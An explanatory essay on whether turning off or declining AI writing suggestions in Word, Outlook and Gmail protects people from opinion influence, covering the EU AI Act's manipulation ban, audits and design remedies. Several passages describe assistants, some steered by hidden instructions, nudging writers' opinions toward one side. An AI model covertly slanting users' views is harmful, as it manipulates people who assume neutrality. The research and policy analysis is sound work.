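Microsoft stopped having text predictions on by default in two stages. *Text Prediction turned off by default in Outlook* (2025) announced that Microsoft would switch predictions off in the new Outlook and on the web, even for people who were using them, who then had to turn them back on themselves. Microsoft's announcement for Word and the remaining versions of Outlook, *Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook*, says more vaguely that the feature "will no longer be turned on by default". Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook*, which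 dates this change to September 2026, notes that it could apply only to new installations or to existing ones as well. If it applies only to new ones, people who already have Word will keep seeing predictions until they find the setting and turn them off.

Microsoft says it wants to give users more control and reduce unwanted interruptions. It does not mention influence on opinions, but the change still reduces exposure to suggestions. Apple also leaves the choice to the user, and its *Get typing suggestions and correct mistakes on Mac* explains how to turn inline predictions on or off in the keyboard settings.

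### Four claims in one

The opt-out framing combines claims that need different evidence:

1. A user can decline a suggestion.
2. A user can switch the feature off.
3. A user never sees suggestions unless she switches them on.
4. A user who doesn't want the feature is untouched by other people's use of it.

Users can decline a suggestion by continuing to type or pressing Esc, according to Microsoft's *Editor text predictions in Word*. They have usually read the suggestion by then, so the evidence on exposure bears on whether being able to decline keeps them safe from influence. One person whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed noticed drifting away from a neutral stance on social media but did not mind, reasoning that "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". This safeguard depends on the writer's opinions staying the same, because she will take back less if the suggestions have changed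 what she disagrees with. Bhat and colleagues also observe that their participants could choose which suggestions to accept but not which ideas the assistant showed them.

Switching the feature off prevents further exposure, and nothing in the experiments contradicts that, but it does not undo the effect of suggestions the user has already read. Users also need a reason to switch it off, such as annoyance, and a biased assistant that writes well may not annoy those who are undecided. In the 2023 experiment, people were more likely to find fault with the suggestions when the assistant contradicted their views. Those who switch an assistant off because of its bias may therefore be mostly people who already disagreed with it, while those without a firm view leave it on.

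The claim that users see no suggestions unless they ask for them is true of Outlook on the web but false of Gmail in the United States. Where it is true, the evidence on exposure does not undermine it, since a suggestion cannot influence someone who never sees it. But users who switch the feature on are exposed like any others. They have agreed to get help with their typing, but have hardly agreed to read arguments for one side of an issue unless the company has told them that its model tends to favour that side.

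Experiments on users who decline suggestions cannot show whether declining protects them from the effects of other people's use, so the relevant evidence comes from readers. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers slightly further than human-written ones did, and those readers were not using an assistant. A woman who has disabled predictions in Word still reads emails, reviews and posts that others wrote with suggestions on. If assistants steer many writers towards the same few topics, she will see those topics more often. Bhat and colleagues add that companies are likely to train future models on text that people wrote with AI, which could entrench the biases of today's models, though they did not test this. No setting on her own computer protects her from what other people publish, so the claim that declining protects users from other people's use is the weakest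 of the four.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI and makes no exception for products that users can switch off. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Two days later, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban.

Article 5 covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy. The objective or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour. Under the full text of the article, the technique must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The law firm Wiggin notes that the practice must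 also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the guidelines treat these conditions as cumulative, so the ban applies only if a system meets all of them.

The Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add wording on manipulation and deception. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which describes this history, says the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

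Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override an output. Makers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine recommends. So the Act does not treat the freedom to decline as a sufficient safeguard. But automation bias leads people to accept too many outputs, and Article 14 does not address outputs that influence people who reject them.

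The duty would not cover most writing assistants anyway. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk fields. E-mail autocomplete does not become high-risk just because a teacher uses it to write to parents, although software that drafts assessments of students' work might count. The Act's list also includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a company whose model leans one way by accident does not have that intention.

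In late 2026, the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation is in force, but its duty of human oversight is not. That duty is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments delaying key obligations and adding further prohibited practices took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade association, gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, says the changes mainly affect deadlines.

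### Whether an unintended lean would break the ban

Suppose the model behind an email program suggests more arguments against the death penalty than for it, because its training text contained more of them. Nobody at the company planned this or knows about it.

The grey text is visible, so it is hard to call it subliminal, even if users don't notice its influence. It is less clear whether it is "purposefully manipulative". "Purposefully" seems to require intention, which is in tension with the view that none is needed. Perhaps a technique can be manipulative because of how it works, whatever its maker wanted. A system that learned by itself to exploit people's loneliness might be an example. But a model that offers ordinary arguments, only more often for one side, does not obviously use such a technique.

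The company could also dispute that the suggestions distort behaviour. The experiments on political issues measured survey answers, and a slightly less firm answer about the death penalty is not a decision in the everyday sense. People who accept a biased sentence have at least done something they might not have done otherwise. For those who accept nothing, behaviour changes only if their opinion later affects how they vote, which the researchers did not track.

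Significant harm would be even harder to establish. A person whose view of GMOs moves by a fraction of a point has not suffered in any obvious way. But the Act also covers harm to groups, and slanted suggestions that moved many voters the same way before a close election might qualify. A regulator would need evidence that the suggestions had changed votes, or were reasonably likely to.

Since every condition has to be met, an unintended bias in autocomplete would probably not break the ban. A company that secretly instructed its assistant to favour one candidate in the month before an election would be much more likely to break it. The researchers' own assistants were closer to that second case, because they ran on hidden instructions. A company that discovers a bias and keeps quiet falls between the two, because it did not create the bias on purpose but would be choosing to keep it from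 then on.

### Ways of reducing exposure

If the law is unlikely to cover accidental bias in writing suggestions, much depends on how companies design their products. Possible remedies differ in how much suggested text they would show users who accept none of it.

| Remedy | What she would still see |
|---|---|
| Off by default | Nothing, unless she turns suggestions on |
| Suggestions only on request | The suggestions she asks for |
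| Sidebar | The suggestions she chooses to look at |
| Several differing options | More text, from more than one side |
| Withholding on contested subjects | Suggestions on other subjects |
| Audits of the model's lean | As many suggestions as before, perhaps less one-sided |
| Written reasons for each decision | Every suggestion, and she has to think about it |

Turning suggestions off by default would probably have the largest effect on the number of people exposed. In an invented example, 1,000 people get a new word processor. If predictions start on, 900 people leave them on, and if predictions start off, 100 turn them on. If 30% of users accept nothing in either case, 270 people read and decline suggestions under the first default and 30 under the second. Real defaults also strongly influence what people end up with. The number under the second default would probably be even lower than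 30, because people who look for a feature usually want to use it. Turning suggestions off by default would not protect people who turn them on, and it would hide the feature from some people who would have liked it.

A writer who has to ask for suggestions can form her own view first. To use Copilot's writing suggestions in Word, she highlights a passage she has already written, requests suggestions, clears the ticks beside those she doesn't want, and decides whether to keep the new text. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites earlier research in which people judged AI advice more critically when they had to request it or wait for it. But someone who asks for a suggestion wants help, and may take it more seriously than grey text that appears uninvited. The experiments on opinions used suggestions that appeared on their own, so they cannot show which tendency is stronger.

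The designs that Bhat and colleagues propose include a sidebar, which works much like suggestions on request, and a choice of several suggestions, which helps only if they argue for different things. Three ways of saying that courts make mistakes push the writer in the same direction as one, and the repetition strengthens the push. The software would have to deliberately request opposing arguments, for example by putting a sentence about wrongful convictions next to one about deterrence. She would then read more arguments, but the selection would be fairer. This suits questions of value better than questions of fact. If she is writing about whether vaccines cause autism, an assistant that gives each side a sentence will mislead her.

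### Withholding suggestions and auditing them

In 2018 Reuters reported that Google had blocked gendered pronouns such as "him" and "her" from Smart Compose. A Google researcher had typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the feature had suggested "Do you want to meet him?" The team tried other solutions before blocking the pronouns. The block caused users little inconvenience, because they can type a pronoun almost as fast as they can accept one. It stopped the software from suggesting that investors are men, but it did not change what users themselves assumed about investors.

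Pronouns are easy to filter because there are only a few of them and a program can check for each one. Contested subjects are harder because no short list of words covers them. A filter could look for "death penalty" or "fracking", but it would miss a sentence about judges who never admit their mistakes, which makes a point about the death penalty without naming it. The company would also have to decide what counts as contested. Standardised testing, for example, is a political issue to some people but routine work for a teacher writing to parents about exam dates.

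An inaccurate filter could even create a bias. If it recognised arguments for the death penalty more reliably than arguments against it, the remaining suggestions would lean further towards abolition. A company would do better to withhold all suggestions while someone is writing about the subject than to remove individual sentences. Grammarly already has a filter of roughly this kind, which it says prevents its models from working on users' texts in contexts where they could cause harm, though it does not list political opinion among those contexts.

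Researchers could audit a model's lean by giving it many neutral openings, such as "The death penalty should", and having independent readers judge which side each continuation takes. Jakesch and colleagues used readers this way to check that their assistants were as one-sided as intended. If 60% of 100 continuations favour abolition, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have almost no lean. With the same percentage of 1,000 continuations, the margin falls to about three points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

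An audit should include openings that already state a position as well as neutral ones, because a model tends to take the writer's side. It might continue "I support the death penalty because" with one weak reason and "I oppose the death penalty because" with a well-argued one. Counting how many suggestions fall on each side would miss that difference.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as an unbiased result. An even split treats both sides alike, but a company might prefer to match public opinion, or to follow the evidence where there is any. A test on a new account also might not show what established users see, because Gmail by default adapts its suggestions to the way each person writes. Google says that nobody else can view these suggestions, including the administrators of the user's organisation. A company could run such tests internally, but outsiders would need its cooperation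 or volunteers who recorded their own screens.

A good audit might find that a model favours abolition in 60% of its suggested sentences, but it would not measure how much those sentences affect people who decline them. It would still let a company tell users something more specific than that AI can make mistakes. General warnings failed in the 2026 experiment. A figure for the issue a user is writing about might work better, but nobody has shown that it would.

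### Written reasons for accepting or rejecting

In September 2026 Tao and colleagues reported an experiment on a more demanding remedy, making people explain their decisions. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to test their position in a debate about teaching. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then offered each student eight suggestions for revising it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed suggestions contained a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuitable for a proposal.

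The researchers randomly divided the students into groups. The main comparison is between 65 students who accepted or rejected each suggestion and 64 who also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| Result | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

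Students who had to give reasons accepted an average of about 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions instead of 2.6. The differences in the other two rows could be due to chance. Another group could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. About the same share of students accepted all eight when they had to decide on each one separately, so extra clicks alone seem to have made little difference. All the students saw a notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

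Requiring reasons may have helped because it made students think, or only because it took time. Excluding those who accepted everything, the typical student spent about five minutes on the decisions when reasons were required and two minutes when they were not. Students may also have taken the request for a reason as a hint that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since students did not become more suspicious of the sound suggestions. They also caution that the percentages are useful only for comparing the groups, because half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce.

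This experiment measured decisions about text and did not test whether reading the suggestions had changed anyone's view of the debate about teaching. The students also received the suggestions as a list after finishing their drafts, when they had already taken a position. The method is better suited to tools that review a finished draft than to inline suggestions, because few people would tolerate having to justify themselves at every pause in an e-mail.

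The students' explanations are more informative about exposure than the acceptance rates are. Of those who rejected the made-up or misapplied theory, 24 wrote that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One student asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" Only 14 of those who rejected the theory mentioned a factual problem.

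A student who rejects a theory because it helps the other side has no reason to doubt that the theory is real. She might leave the session believing that researchers have found evidence against her position, although none of it appears in her proposal. In the research on repeated claims, people were less swayed by repetition if they had judged whether a statement was true, but many of these students seem to have judged only whether a suggestion was useful. Tao and colleagues recommend prompts that tell people what to check and what evidence to look for. Asking a writer "Is this true?" might protect her beliefs better than asking why she rejected the suggestion, and researchers could test this by adding an opinion survey to the same design.

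### What declining does protect

The makers of these products can fairly object that researchers made the tested assistants one-sided on purpose. Bhat and colleagues call their assistant an "analytic extreme", chosen to make its influence easier to see, and say their strongest conclusions apply to opinionated systems. Many e-mail suggestions are greetings, thank-yous or meeting times. A model with a slight bias would presumably have a smaller effect than one with hidden instructions to argue for one side, perhaps too small for an ordinary-sized experiment to detect.

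However, Bhat and colleagues also point out that models with no such instructions still have political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to present some arguments and examples instead of others. Google tells Smart Compose users that language models can reflect human cognitive biases. Lichtenberg puts the number of Gmail users at 3 billion. If a small lean shifted even a small share of them in the same direction, the total effect could matter even though no individual would notice it.

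No assistant could suggest anything about politics without influencing some users' opinions, and a company might also point out that newspapers, teachers and friends influence people too. Not all such influence is manipulation. But people usually know that a columnist has a point of view, and they choose to read the column. An inline suggestion completes a writer's sentence while she is still working out what to say, and she may assume that it is neutral. That is a good reason to tell users about any known lean in the suggestions and to let them choose when suggestions appear.

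Declining suggestions also protects what a person writes. A writer who accepts nothing publishes only sentences she has typed. She does not put her name to a claim about the Eighth Amendment that she cannot defend, and the AI does not make her opinion sound more extreme than it is, which happened to writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues. She may have taken a topic from a suggestion or put its point in her own words, but people do the same with books and conversations, and we still consider the writing theirs.

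Microsoft's promise about changes to a document and Google's about what Gmail sends are therefore sound for what they cover. Grammarly's claim that informed decisions make AI safe depends more on what the user knows. To make an informed decision about an argument for standardised testing, a user would need to know that the assistant had been set up to favour the tests, but most people in the experiments thought their assistant was balanced.
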